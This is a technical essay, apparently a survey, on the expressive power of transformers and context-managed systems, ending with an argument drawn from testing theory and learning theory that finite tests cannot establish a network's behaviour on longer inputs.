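These results apply to a single transformer that handles inputs of every length. A family of transformers whose vectors get wider as the input grows needs a separate condition, because it has a different model for each length. Developers build such families. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, cite the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, in which Meta doubled the width of its largest model's vectors and raised the context window from 4,096 tokens to 128,000.

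London and Kanade therefore extend log-space uniformity from circuits to transformers. They require one log-space machine that, given *n*, prints the weights of the transformer for inputs of length *n*, and another that, given *n* and a position *i*, prints the encoding of that position. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and contrasts it with a stricter one, "fully uniform", in which a single transformer with a single encoding scheme handles every length.

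The names are confusingly similar, so it helps to compare the definitions by what they allow.

| Kind of transformer | Weights | Positional encoding | Can decide *H*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-uniform (Li and colleagues) | any choice for each length | any choice for each length | yes |
| "Completely uniform" (Kozachinskiy and Steifer) | the same for all lengths | the same for all lengths, but any function of position | yes |
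| Log-space-uniform (London and Kanade) | printed from *n* by a log-space machine | computed from *n* and *i* by a log-space machine | no |
| "Fully uniform" (Svete and colleagues) | the same for all lengths | one scheme, computed by a log-space machine | no |

If a program can compute everything the network uses, *H* is therefore excluded, even if the weights change with length. Otherwise, *H* may not be excluded, even if everything stays the same at all lengths.

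If a program can construct the network for each input length, the choice between one network and a family may make little difference. Svete and colleagues study transformers that get extra blank tokens as working space and pass the input through the same layers repeatedly. When the number of passes grows like a power of $\log n$ and the precision grows at least like $\log n$, fully uniform transformers and log-space-uniform families recognise exactly the same languages. With a constant number of passes, the two definitions correspond to different uniformity conditions on threshold circuits.

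Even in uniform families, positional encodings can easily hide computation done outside the transformer. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) say in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that their constructions depend crucially on encodings that carry information the transformer could not compute itself. Yang and colleagues recommend stating how hard it is to compute any part of a construction that depends on length. They suggest requiring that a program can find the weights and encodings for lengths up to *N* in time polynomial in $\log N$. For large *N*, such a program would not have time to write out a table with one entry per position.

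### Weights with infinitely many digits

So far the weights have been finite strings. In much of the mathematics of neural networks, they are real numbers, and a single real number can encode advice for every input length.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied this question for recurrent networks in the 1990s, in papers including *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994). A recurrent network reads the input one symbol at a time and feeds its own outputs back in at the next step. Fixed recurrent networks running in polynomial time decide exactly the languages in P/poly if their weights can be any real numbers, and exactly those in P if their weights must be rational (fractions of whole numbers).

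To see how the advice gets in, write all the advice strings one after another as a single sequence of bits $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ and turn it into one number, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1 in base four:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{2b_k + 1}{4^k}$$

The network's basic operation σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The first bit stored in *r* is $b_1 = \sigma(4r - 2)$, and $4r - 2b_1 - 1$ holds the remaining bits. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the number *r* is 0.859375. Then $4r - 2$ is 1.4375, which σ turns into 1, and the number holding the remaining bits is 0.4375. Repeating the step on 0.4375 gives −0.25, which σ turns into 0, and leaves 0.75. A third step gives the last bit, 1. The base-four code leaves a gap between numbers that start with a 0 and numbers that start with a 1, so reading a bit never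 requires σ to separate two almost equal values.

For an input of length *n*, the network skips the advice for shorter lengths and then uses $\alpha_n$. If $\alpha_k$ has $k^2$ bits, then at length 100 it skips 328,350 bits and reads the next 10,000, which takes polynomial time. In polynomial time, the network cannot compute anything outside P/poly, because an error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor at each step. After *T* steps, only the leading digits of the weights, in a number proportional to *T*, can affect the answer, and these digits fit in a polynomial-length advice string.

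A rational weight is different because anyone can write it down in full. It is a constant in a program, so the network can compute only what an ordinary program could.

Transformers with real-valued weights can also recognise undecidable languages. Dooley and colleagues use Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a particular universal machine halts when it reads random bits as its program. No algorithm can compute all the digits of Ω. Their transformer has one layer and no positional encoding. It attends equally to every position to find the fraction *x* of 1s in the input, then computes $\max(0, \Omega - x)$. It answers yes if the result is positive, so it recognises the strings in which the fraction of 1s is below Ω. An algorithm that decided this language could be used to compare Ω with any fraction and so find all its digits. The language is therefore undecidable.

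They also show that a transformer cannot extract every digit of a real number. To output the *b*-th bit of a number *x*, a transformer's answer must switch between yes and no about $2^b$ times as *x* increases from 0 to 1. On inputs of length *n*, a fixed transformer can switch at most $2^{O(n^4)}$ times, so it cannot output bits far beyond position $n^4$. This limit still allows a polynomial amount of advice, but it refutes the idea that infinite precision lets a transformer compute anything. Dooley and colleagues prove that transformers cannot compute some functions even if the weights and encodings may change arbitrarily with length.

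None of these constructions works on a real computer because, as Li and colleagues note, networks are typically trained and used with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number can hold only eight base-four digits, which gives the recurrent network eight bits of advice. Rounding Ω makes the language in the second example decidable, although the change would be hard to detect by testing. Rounding to 16 bits after the point gives a value within 1/131,072 of Ω. Among strings of length 1,000, the original and rounded languages can then disagree for at most one of the 1,001 possible numbers of 1s.

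Trained models also seem to store little of importance in the last digits of their weights. Dooley and colleagues point out that developers routinely convert them to lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, though they use this to argue a different point, that real transformers do not exploit rounding.

### How much a trillion weights can store

With a fixed number of weights at a fixed precision, then, the advice is finite. It is also very large. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain

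$$10^{12} \times 16 = 1.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits}$$

For a language like *H*, in which all strings of the same length get the same answer, this could store an arbitrary answer for each of the first 16 trillion lengths. Nobody could test that range, because trying even one string at each length would mean reading about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ symbols, which would take four billion years at a billion symbols a second. For lengths up to a million, about the size of the largest current context windows, a million bits are enough, and they would fit into 62,500 weights, or one weight in every 16 million.

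Looking up the right entry also takes some weights, but not many. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes how to store any string of bits in a square block of weights, one bit per weight, with a small circuit that reads it out row by row. The number of weights in the circuit is proportional to *b* for a *b*-by-*b* block, so a million one-bit answers would take a 1,000-by-1,000 block and a circuit with some multiple of 1,000 weights. Storing one bit per weight is less compact than using all 16 bits, but the block and circuit would still be about a millionth of the network.

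For most languages, a complete table needs an entry for every string, or $2^{n+1} - 2$ entries for the non-empty bit strings up to length *n*. A trillion weights can hold this table up to length 42 but not up to 43. A table of only the strings that a tester uses is much smaller. A billion test strings of 100 bits each, stored in full with their answers, take up about 6.3 billion weights, less than one per cent of the trillion.

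These figures are capacities, and they don't show that training produces such tables. Storing arbitrary answers by length would be of little use to a model trained on ordinary text, and most of its capacity presumably goes to facts and patterns in that text. The figures do show that a network's finite size doesn't ensure that testing would expose such a table. The network can store answers for only finitely many lengths, but those may extend far beyond the longest length tested.

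Exhaustive testing can show that a network is not just a lookup table. A complete table for strings of up to 50 bits has about 140 times as many entries as a network with a trillion 16-bit weights has bits. If a network of that size classifies all those strings correctly, it must be using some regularity in the language. But it may still switch to another rule for longer strings, and storing the number 50 takes only six bits.

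## What happens when the input outgrows the context window

If a network switches rules at length 50, that switch is a property of the network, but the network has no defined behaviour on its own for inputs longer than its context window. Some other procedure must choose which tokens it receives at each step, so a claim about inputs of every length is about both the network and that procedure.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, give a formal model of the combination, which they call a fixed system. It has three parts. The transformer *T* turns any string of *N* tokens into probabilities for the next token, and its weights, window and precision never change. The decoding rule *D* picks one token from those probabilities, for instance the most probable. The context manager *C* stores the text so far, written *r*, and selects the part *w* that goes into the window. Initially *r* is the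 input. The system then repeats three operations until a stopping condition holds:

$$w^{(t)} = C_w(r^{(t)}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(T(w^{(t)})), \qquad r^{(t+1)} = C_r(\hat{x}_{t+1}, r^{(t)})$$

For a yes-or-no question, it finishes by producing a special "accept" or "reject" token.

This definition allows almost anything as a context manager. A manager that can run Python programs gives the system the full power of a computer, whatever *T* is. To find out what the transformer contributes, Cui and colleagues consider only simple managers, which hold tokens in a structure such as a queue and move a fixed number of them at a time.

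### How much memory each context manager provides

The choice of manager determines how much information the system can store about a long input, and so limits which languages it can decide.

| What the manager does | Memory for an input of length *n* | Languages such systems can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the oldest tokens | constant | only regular ones |
| Replaces old text with a summary | constant | only regular ones |
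| Reads from the front of the text, removing one token and adding one at the end | proportional to *n* | exactly those that need at most this much memory |
| The same, but can add two tokens | unlimited | all that an algorithm can decide |
| Reads and writes an external memory | unlimited | all that an algorithm can decide |

A regular language is one that some finite automaton recognises. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model whose input has a bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. If the model drops the oldest tokens, it can't recognise even a simple regular language such as parity. When the context window holds *N* bits and the input has *N* + 1, the first bit never reaches the network.

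Replacing earlier text with a shorter summary works better, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a command that does this. In Cui and colleagues' version, the manager fills the window from the front of the text, adds an instruction to summarise, and replaces that text with the summary. The system can still compute parity this way, because the summary only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

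The proof that such a system decides only regular languages simulates it with a Turing machine whose reading head never moves left. The machine copies input tokens into a workspace of *N* cells, does the transformer's arithmetic in a fixed amount of additional space, and overwrites the old tokens with the summary. Because the workspace does not grow with the input, it has finitely many possible contents, so the machine is a finite automaton. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the window alone has about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents.

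Cui and colleagues name three tasks that no such system can do at every length: checking that the two halves of *x*#*x* match, recognising palindromes, and checking a binary addition. A counting argument shows why the first is impossible. Suppose the manager reserves 1,000 of the million tokens for the summary. There are then about $10^{5{,}000}$ possible summaries but more than $10^{300{,}000}$ strings of 999,000 bits, so two different strings *x* and *y* must get the same summary. From then on, the system can't distinguish them, so it gives the same answer to *x*#*x* and *y*#*x*, although only the first has matching halves. The system therefore fails on some input of about two million tokens, however well it was trained.

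The third manager treats the text as a queue. The window covers the first *N* tokens. At each step, the network produces one token, and the manager adds it to the end of the text and removes the first token. Every token of the input eventually passes through the window, and the network can keep information by writing it again at the end. The text never gets longer, so a Turing machine with memory proportional to *n* can simulate the system.

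Cui and colleagues combine two results to show that the queue can use all this memory. First, they show that a one-layer transformer with a window of two tokens can implement any table that assigns an output symbol to each pair of symbols. Its attention recovers both symbols, and its feed-forward network has one unit for each possible pair. Second, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that rules of this kind can simulate any Turing machine that uses memory proportional to *n*.

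The difficulty is to move the machine's head along a tape that only ever rotates. Suppose the queue holds *a b c\* d*, where the star marks the position of the head. Each step looks at the first two symbols, copies the first one to the end and then deletes it from the front. The star moves left if the rules attach it to the copy of a symbol whose right-hand neighbour has it:

$$a\,b\,c^*d \;\to\; b\,c^*d\,a \;\to\; c^*d\,a\,b^* \;\to\; d\,a\,b^*c$$

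After three steps the star is on *b*. A move to the right is much slower, because information in the queue naturally travels left. Schuurmans and colleagues send signals round the queue until one reaches the right-hand neighbour, which takes $n(n-1)^2 + n + 1$ steps. For a queue of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 99 steps and a move to the right takes 980,201. The construction shows what is possible, but it is not efficient.

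If the network can sometimes produce two tokens for one it removes, the queue can grow. Schuurmans and colleagues call this extended autoregressive decoding, and prove that it is enough to simulate any Turing machine. An external memory has the same effect. In his 2023 paper, Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, and used a fixed set of prompts as the program. Without any change to the model's weights, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. In the later paper, he and his colleagues concede that external software that parsed the model's outputs did some of the computing.

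### A finite check that covers every length

Schuurmans and colleagues also tested whether a trained model could serve as the network in their queue system. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules, each of which maps a pair of symbols to one or two new symbols. They found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

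In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules, only 14 of which produce two symbols. An automated search used the mistakes made by Meta's Llama 4 to improve the prompt until the model applied every rule correctly.

Here a finite set of tests does establish behaviour on inputs of every length. Each call to the network depends only on the prompt and two symbols, and the tests cover every pair that has a rule. A longer input requires more calls, but the tests already cover each of them. This conclusion holds only if the network is deterministic, so the experimenters always took the most probable token and fixed the random seeds. The manager must also run the queue correctly and never run out of storage.

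The result concerns one prompt and one unusual way of running the model, so it doesn't show how Llama 4 handles a long document in an ordinary chat. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a small encoder and decoder to translate between the machine's symbols and the random network's inputs and outputs. Above a certain size, the random networks also passed all 1,857 tests.

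They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not give it its computational power. They argue that when a model fails a reasoning test, the cause is the prompt and not an inherent limit of the model. They are right that some prompt could succeed with an unlimited queue. But a tester examines a model with a particular prompt and a particular manager, and that combined system did fail the test.

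### Are transformers Turing-complete?

A kind of device is Turing-complete if, for every function an algorithm can compute, some single device of that kind computes it on inputs of every length. Many papers describe transformers as Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues examined fourteen of these works and found that all of them let the window grow with the input or with the text generated. Twelve also let the precision grow or put no limit on it. In their view, such proofs are about scaling families of models and do not show that a single model is universal, just as a family of circuits does not show that a single circuit is universal.

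*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) is the hardest case for this objection. Earlier constructions needed more parameters or higher precision for longer inputs, but this one keeps both fixed. Only the context window has to grow, and its size depends on how much memory the computation uses, not on its running time. This is a large saving for many problems. For example, trying every setting of the variables in a formula takes exponentially many steps, but requires only enough memory for the formula and one setting.

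Their proof also uses a queue, but puts it inside the window. Each token records a tape symbol and a machine state. If the window has length *s*, the positional encoding gives the value 2 to the oldest token in a full window, 1 to the newest and 0 to all the others. Attention goes to the highest value, so the network fetches the symbol from the oldest token and combines it with the state in the newest. A feed-forward network looks up the machine's next move and writes it as a new token, and the oldest token drops out of the window. Until the window is full, the newest token has the highest value, and the network writes blanks. The construction has one layer and one attention head. Handling a longer input requires changing *s* in the formula for the positional encoding, but none of the weights.

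Cui and colleagues reply that the window still grows, so this too is a scaling family. Li and Wang regard a longer window as unavoidable, since a transformer cannot read an input longer than its window. That is true of a transformer by itself, but the system with a two-token window can read inputs of any length because its manager stores the rest of the text.

Whether the same weights with a longer window count as a different model depends on why one is asking. In Cui and colleagues' definition, *T* is a function on strings of exactly *N* tokens, so a new *N* gives a new function. By this definition, Li and Wang have not shown that any single system computes a function at every length. But their series is uniform, because a short program can write out every member given only *s*, much as one processor can work with different amounts of memory. People call ordinary computers Turing-complete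 in the same loose sense, although each has finite memory.

Advice can enter only through the choice of *s*. The simulated machine can find out whether *s* is odd or even by going once round the queue. A choice of *s* that followed no rule could therefore carry one bit of advice per input length, enough for the undecidable language *H*, but a choice that a program calculates from *n* adds nothing.

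We know what a longer window does to Li and Wang's constructed network, because the proof covers every *s*. But in a trained model, a longer window creates distances between tokens that may never have occurred in training, so test results at one window length are evidence about another only if there is some reason to think the change is harmless.

### One network with an unlimited window

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues study the opposite case, a transformer that can attend to a text of any length and write any number of intermediate tokens, but whose weights stay the same. They ask whether such a network could be Turing-complete without a context manager.

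A network with fixed precision cannot perform some tasks correctly on inputs of every length. One example is arithmetic, including sums such as 1+1+1, whose value changes each time we add another "+1". The network in this example uses rotary positional encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens as an angle. Rounding leaves only finitely many angles, so the encoding repeats after some number of positions *C*. If we insert *C* more copies of "+1" into a very long sum, each new position has the same vector and the same encoded distance as a huge number of existing positions.

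If the new positions' terms in the softmax round to zero, those positions contribute nothing. If not, the many identical terms add up to more than the largest number the format can hold, and Qiao and colleagues' rounding rules then set every attention share to zero. Either way, the layer's output stays the same. Repeating the argument for each layer and each generated token shows that the network gives the same answer to two sums with different values.

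The theorem as stated covers only tasks with infinitely many different answers, which excludes yes-or-no questions. But the proof shows that the output eventually repeats as copies are added, so it also rules out deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is a power of two. It does not rule out parity, which also repeats. With four decimal places, the proof may need trillions of copies for each layer, so it does not directly apply to a window of a million tokens.

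For networks with unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues bound the influence of a single token. If two inputs of length *n* differ in one token other than the last, the outputs of a transformer *F* with *L* layers differ by at most

$$C_F\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C_F$ depends on the network but not on the input. The scores in attention stay within fixed limits, so no position can receive more than a constant times $1/n$ of the attention. In the first layer, one token's influence therefore falls like $1/n$. Later layers also pick up its influence indirectly, through all the positions in between, and this adds a factor of $\ln n$ for each layer. Qiao and colleagues construct a network that attains the bound up to a constant, so no better formula of this kind holds for all transformers.

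For three layers, the fraction falls from 0.05 at a thousand tokens to about 0.0002 at a million. The constant can easily outweigh it, though, so the bound describes what must eventually happen as inputs grow, but not the length at which it starts. In the proof, scores between −10 and 10 allow a single position to receive up to $e^{20}/n$ of the attention, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. That is no restriction at a million tokens, where a trained network may well attend almost entirely to one token.

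It does imply that no fixed network of this kind can do arithmetic at every length while always scoring the right token above the others by a fixed margin. Changing one symbol in a long expression can change the answer, but it barely changes the network's scores. The same reasoning applies to parity. This doesn't contradict Kozachinskiy and Steifer's parity transformer, because its positional encodings grow without limit, while rotary encodings stay bounded.

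Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues prove the weaker result that training has probability zero of producing a network that is right at every length. They assume that each solution can be written out in only a few acceptable ways, and that training spreads its results smoothly over all real-valued weights. The second assumption fails on any real computer, where the weights have only finitely many possible values and each may have a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues say that none of their unlimited-precision results carry over to finite precision. They also leave open whether a single transformer with unlimited precision would be Turing-complete without these assumptions.

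### Agents that work one step at a time

Adding a memory and simple tools removes the limit. Qiao and colleagues define an agent that works in rounds. In each round, one transformer decides whether to continue, a tool fetches a small piece of the memory, a second transformer processes that piece, and another tool writes the result back. They prove that for any Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same outputs, carrying out one step of the machine per round. The transformers have fixed precision. The tools only search for, replace and delete symbols, and they are the same for every Turing machine.

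As defined, this agent is not quite a fixed system, because the transformer that decides whether to continue reads the whole memory, which may outgrow any context window. This looks easy to fix, since that transformer only has to detect whether the machine has halted, and the small piece that the tool fetches already contains the machine's state.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.5-Air. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and answered in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the model chose an operator, a tool fetched it with its two operands, the model calculated the result, and a tool put the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and did not correct the model's mistakes.

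At 30 operators, the agents were more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. Across all lengths, GLM's accuracy rose from 72.92 to 83.38 per cent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agents did no better and sometimes did worse.

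All these expressions fit easily into the models' context windows, so the experiment does not test the theorems about unbounded length. It shows that dividing a calculation into small steps helped three fairly weak models, but that each added step can also fail. An expression with 30 operators takes the agent 60 calls. If each call were right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent would get about 94 per cent of such expressions right. With 3,000 operators it would need 6,000 calls and succeed about once in 400 attempts. A theorem about every length needs steps that never fail, so it mattered that Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

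## Why passing finitely many tests does not settle longer inputs

The 1,857 tests of Llama 4 covered every length only because the experimenters knew how the queue splits a long computation into steps on two symbols each. A tester who gives a network whole strings and records its answers has no such knowledge, so the following argument applies:

1. Any finite set of tests has a longest input. Call its length *N*.
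2. For every language *L* there is another language that agrees with it on all strings up to length *N* and differs on longer ones.
3. The tests reveal only the network's answers to the test strings.
4. The results would therefore be the same whichever of the two languages the network decides, so they do not establish its behaviour beyond *N*.

One way to construct the second language is to keep the answers for *L* up to length *N* and reverse them afterwards. Writing |*x*| for the length of *x*,

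$$L' = \{x \in L : |x| \le N\} \cup \{x \notin L : |x| > N\}$$

If *L* is parity and *N* is 50, *L'* gives the opposite answer to parity on every string of 51 bits or more.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is true of any finite set of tests. To draw a conclusion about longer inputs, a tester must either have some other reason to exclude languages like *L'* or learn something about the network besides its answers. In 1972 Edsger Dijkstra said of programs in general that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. A few years later Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a rule for choosing tests that only a correct program could pass. Other researchers soon recognised that no computable rule meets Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, as Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*.

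Ordinary programs can behave like *L'*, even though *L'* looks contrived. A program for majority might count the 1s and the 0s in two eight-bit counters and answer yes if the first count is larger. It is right on every string of up to 255 bits. On a string of 256 1s, the first counter wraps round to zero and the program answers no, although it contains no instruction to change behaviour at that length. Peleska (2008) calls this the time-bomb problem, and concludes that testing cannot establish equivalence if the tester knows nothing about a system's internal states.

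Some examples from mathematics involve no hardware limit. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that for every *n* above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is *n* = 906,150,257.

### Uniform families have the same problem

In a non-uniform family, the circuit for 51-bit inputs can compute any of the $2^{2^{51}}$ assignments of answers to those inputs, and perfect results on all shorter strings exclude none of them. Exactly half of these assignments give the right answer on any particular 51-bit string, so if all were equally likely, the circuit would have a 1/2 chance of being right on that string even after passing every test on shorter strings. Knowing that the language is in P/poly does not help, because membership restricts a language only asymptotically.

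Uniformity excludes most ways of continuing beyond length *N*, including all those that no program can compute. But a family that computes parity up to length *N* and answers "yes" to every longer input can still be uniform. The program that prints its circuits only has to compare *n* with the constant *N* to decide which kind of circuit to print, so the family meets even the log-space condition. Uniformity therefore ensures that some rule covers the longer inputs, but that rule may treat them differently from the tested ones.

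A bound on the size of the program is more useful. There are fewer than $2^{s+1}$ programs of at most *s* bits, so there are only finitely many pairs of them. Each pair that decides different languages has a shortest string on which the two programs disagree. Correct answers on every string up to the length of the longest of these leave only one possible language. The second premise then fails, because no program of at most *s* bits agrees with the right language up to that length and differs from it on a longer string.

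The length needed may be enormous, since a short program can contain an expression such as $2^{1000}$ and change its behavior at inputs of that length. Whether anyone can calculate a sufficient length depends on the kind of program. A real network also belongs to a finite set, because it has finitely many weights of finite precision, but this alone is a weak restriction because a trillion weights can store a very large number of separate answers.

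### Reliable tests and adequate tests

In 1982, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin asked when there is test data that demonstrates correctness, and whether a program can find it. They used two notions of correctness. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti connect these notions with two properties of a test set.

Suppose there is a known correct program. A test set is *reliable* for a program *P* if agreement between *P* and the correct program on every test guarantees that they agree on every input. Such a set always exists. If the programs disagree on some input, the set containing just that input is reliable, and if they never disagree, the empty set is reliable. But to know which of these sets to use, the tester must already know whether *P* is correct.

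Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000), in *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets*, prove a similar result about statements in arithmetic. Any statement of the form "every *n* has this property" has a finite test set. If there is a counterexample, the set runs up to the first one. So if a program can check the property for each *n*, the statement's truth depends on a finite calculation. But no general method can compute how far the calculation must go, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Calude and colleagues add that someone who has checked far enough may not realise it.

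Suppose the tester has no correct program to compare with, but has a set of alternatives that includes at least one correct program. A test set is *adequate* for *P* if it distinguishes *P* from every alternative that is not equivalent to it. One well-chosen input per alternative is enough if there are finitely many, but if there are infinitely many, there may be no adequate finite test set. For example, if the alternatives to parity include, for every length *m*, a program that switches at *m*, any finite test set will miss nearly all of them.

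The number of tests needed to identify the right program depends on how the candidates differ. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate programs. But some collections of candidates require many more tests in the worst case. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers the sets that contain exactly one string of *n* bits. Asking whether a particular string is in the set may eliminate only one possibility, so finding the right set can take $2^n - 1$ questions. The same difficulty arises for a network that might be wrong on a single 50-bit string.

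At the other extreme, a single test can be enough. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, study programs in a small subset of LISP that only take nested lists apart and rearrange the pieces. If all the items in the test input are different, the output shows where each piece came from. For example, a program that turns the pair (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *a*) must be swapping its two halves. Budd and colleagues prove that if two such programs agree on any one input of this kind, they agree wherever both are defined, provided that neither program separates two pieces only to join them again. Dijkstra's remark is therefore too strong if the tester knows enough about the program. These programs contain no conditions, so they cannot check the input's size and behave differently because of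 it.

Budd and colleagues proved that no algorithm can produce an adequate test set for every program. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any two programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent, by running both on an adequate test set for *P*. They would be equivalent if they agreed on every test, and not equivalent otherwise. But no algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general.

Bergadano and Gunetti work in the opposite direction. Their procedure starts with no tests and searches a set of alternative programs for one that agrees with *P* on all the tests so far. It then looks for an input on which the two programs differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests. If the programs are equivalent, it removes the alternative from the set. It repeats these steps until no such alternative remains. They prove that the resulting tests are adequate when the set is finite and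 equivalence within it is decidable.

Both groups use knowledge about programmers to choose the alternatives. Budd and colleagues assume that a competent programmer has written either a correct program or one close to it, while Bergadano and Gunetti ask the programmer which mistakes are likely. The choice of alternatives is much less clear for a trained network, because nobody wrote its weights with a method in mind. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, treats the step from passing tests to being correct as a hypothesis that the tester should state. Stating the hypothesis seems good practice for a network too, even when nobody can prove it.

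### Gold's learner is eventually right

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner who has only an infinite list of possible languages can still identify the right one in the limit, which means that after finitely many wrong guesses the learner makes the same correct guess forever. In testing, the learner is the tester, and the right language is the one the network decides.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates Gold's result for inputs of increasing length. A program lists descriptions of languages, each with an algorithm that always determines whether a given string is in the language. For each *N*, the learner sees the correct answers for all strings up to length *N* and guesses the first language on the list that fits them.

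Suppose the network decides parity, and the list begins as follows:

| Place on the list | Strings that get the answer yes | First length at which it disagrees with parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all strings | 1 |
| 2 | strings of even length | 1 |
| 3 | as in parity up to length 3, then all strings | 4 |
| 4 | as in parity | never |
| 5 | as in parity up to length 1,000, then all strings | 1,001 |

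After seeing the strings of up to three bits, the learner guesses language 3, which is wrong. At length 4 it switches to language 4 and keeps that guess from then on. The same argument works in general, because only finitely many wrong languages come before the right one, and each disagrees with it on some string. Once the tests include one such string for each of these wrong languages, the right language is the first that fits.

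But the learner gets no signal that it has reached the right language. The evidence at length 4 also fits language 5, and if the network decided language 5, the learner would go on guessing parity until length 1,001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Shafer (2021) makes the same comparison with science in *Language Identification in the Limit*, since scientists never get confirmation that a hypothesis is correct.

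Gold also defined a stronger criterion, finite identification, in which the learner stops after finitely many examples and knows that its answer is right. Bergadano and Gunetti point out that this corresponds to an adequate test set. They cite work by Cherniavsky and Smith showing that many simple classes of programs allow identification in the limit but have no finite adequate test sets. Gold's theorem is therefore consistent with the argument about finite tests. It guarantees that a tester who never stops will eventually be right, but anyone deciding whether to use a network must do so after finitely many tests.

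Even this guarantee requires the learner to see both yes and no answers. Gold proved that a learner that sees only strings in the language cannot succeed on any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. A tester can ask a network about any string, so this further difficulty doesn't apply.

### Random tests bound the failure rate at one length

Most people who use software do not need proof that it is right on every input, and would be satisfied with a low probability of failure. At a fixed length, random tests can give them that. Suppose that a tester draws *q* strings independently from a probability distribution *D* and the network gets them all right. If its failure rate on strings drawn from *D* is at least ε, the probability of this result is at most

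$$(1-\varepsilon)^q$$

For ε = 0.001 and *q* = 3,000, this is about 0.0497. A tester who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, however many possible strings there are. Angluin uses random tests in this way when no one can say whether a proposed description is exactly right. The learner then ends with a description that is probably approximately correct, in the sense Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

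The bound applies only to the distribution *D*. Suppose that *D* makes all strings of 100 bits equally likely, and that the network is wrong on every string with fewer than twenty 1s. A random string has so few 1s about once in 7.4 billion draws, so 3,000 tests will almost certainly find no failures. But a user whose strings are nearly all 0s will see failures often. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when its distribution matches the way people will use the software, and a tester should at least try to match it.

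Testing at length 100 also gives no information about length 101. *D* assigns probability zero to every string of 101 bits, so a network that is wrong on all of them can still have a failure rate of zero under *D*. More tests at length 100 improve only the estimate for length 100.

Drawing the length at random too does not settle the longer inputs. No probability distribution makes all lengths equally likely, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. Under any distribution, the lengths beyond some point have a total probability below 0.1 per cent, so the network could fail on all of them without violating the bound. For example, if the string ends with probability 1/100 after each bit, the average length is 100 bits and only 0.1 per cent of strings are longer than 687 bits. With three million tests, a thousand times as many, the tester can bound the failure rate by one in a million,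 but this raises the 687-bit limit only to about 1,374 bits.

A tester can instead choose a maximum length, such as a million bits, and make all lengths up to it equally likely. A failure rate just below 0.1 per cent still allows the network to fail on every string at almost a thousand of these lengths, possibly the longest ones. Probable correctness is therefore enough when the tests have roughly the same distribution of lengths as the inputs in use. It is not enough for someone who tests only short inputs because long ones take too much computation, and then relies on the network's answers to long ones.

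### Grue emeralds and quus

The choice between parity and its switching variants resembles a problem posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined an object as *grue* if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. All the emeralds examined before *t* are both green and grue. An emerald first examined after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. Goodman asked why we should expect it to be green. Strings no longer than *N* correspond to the emeralds examined before *t*.

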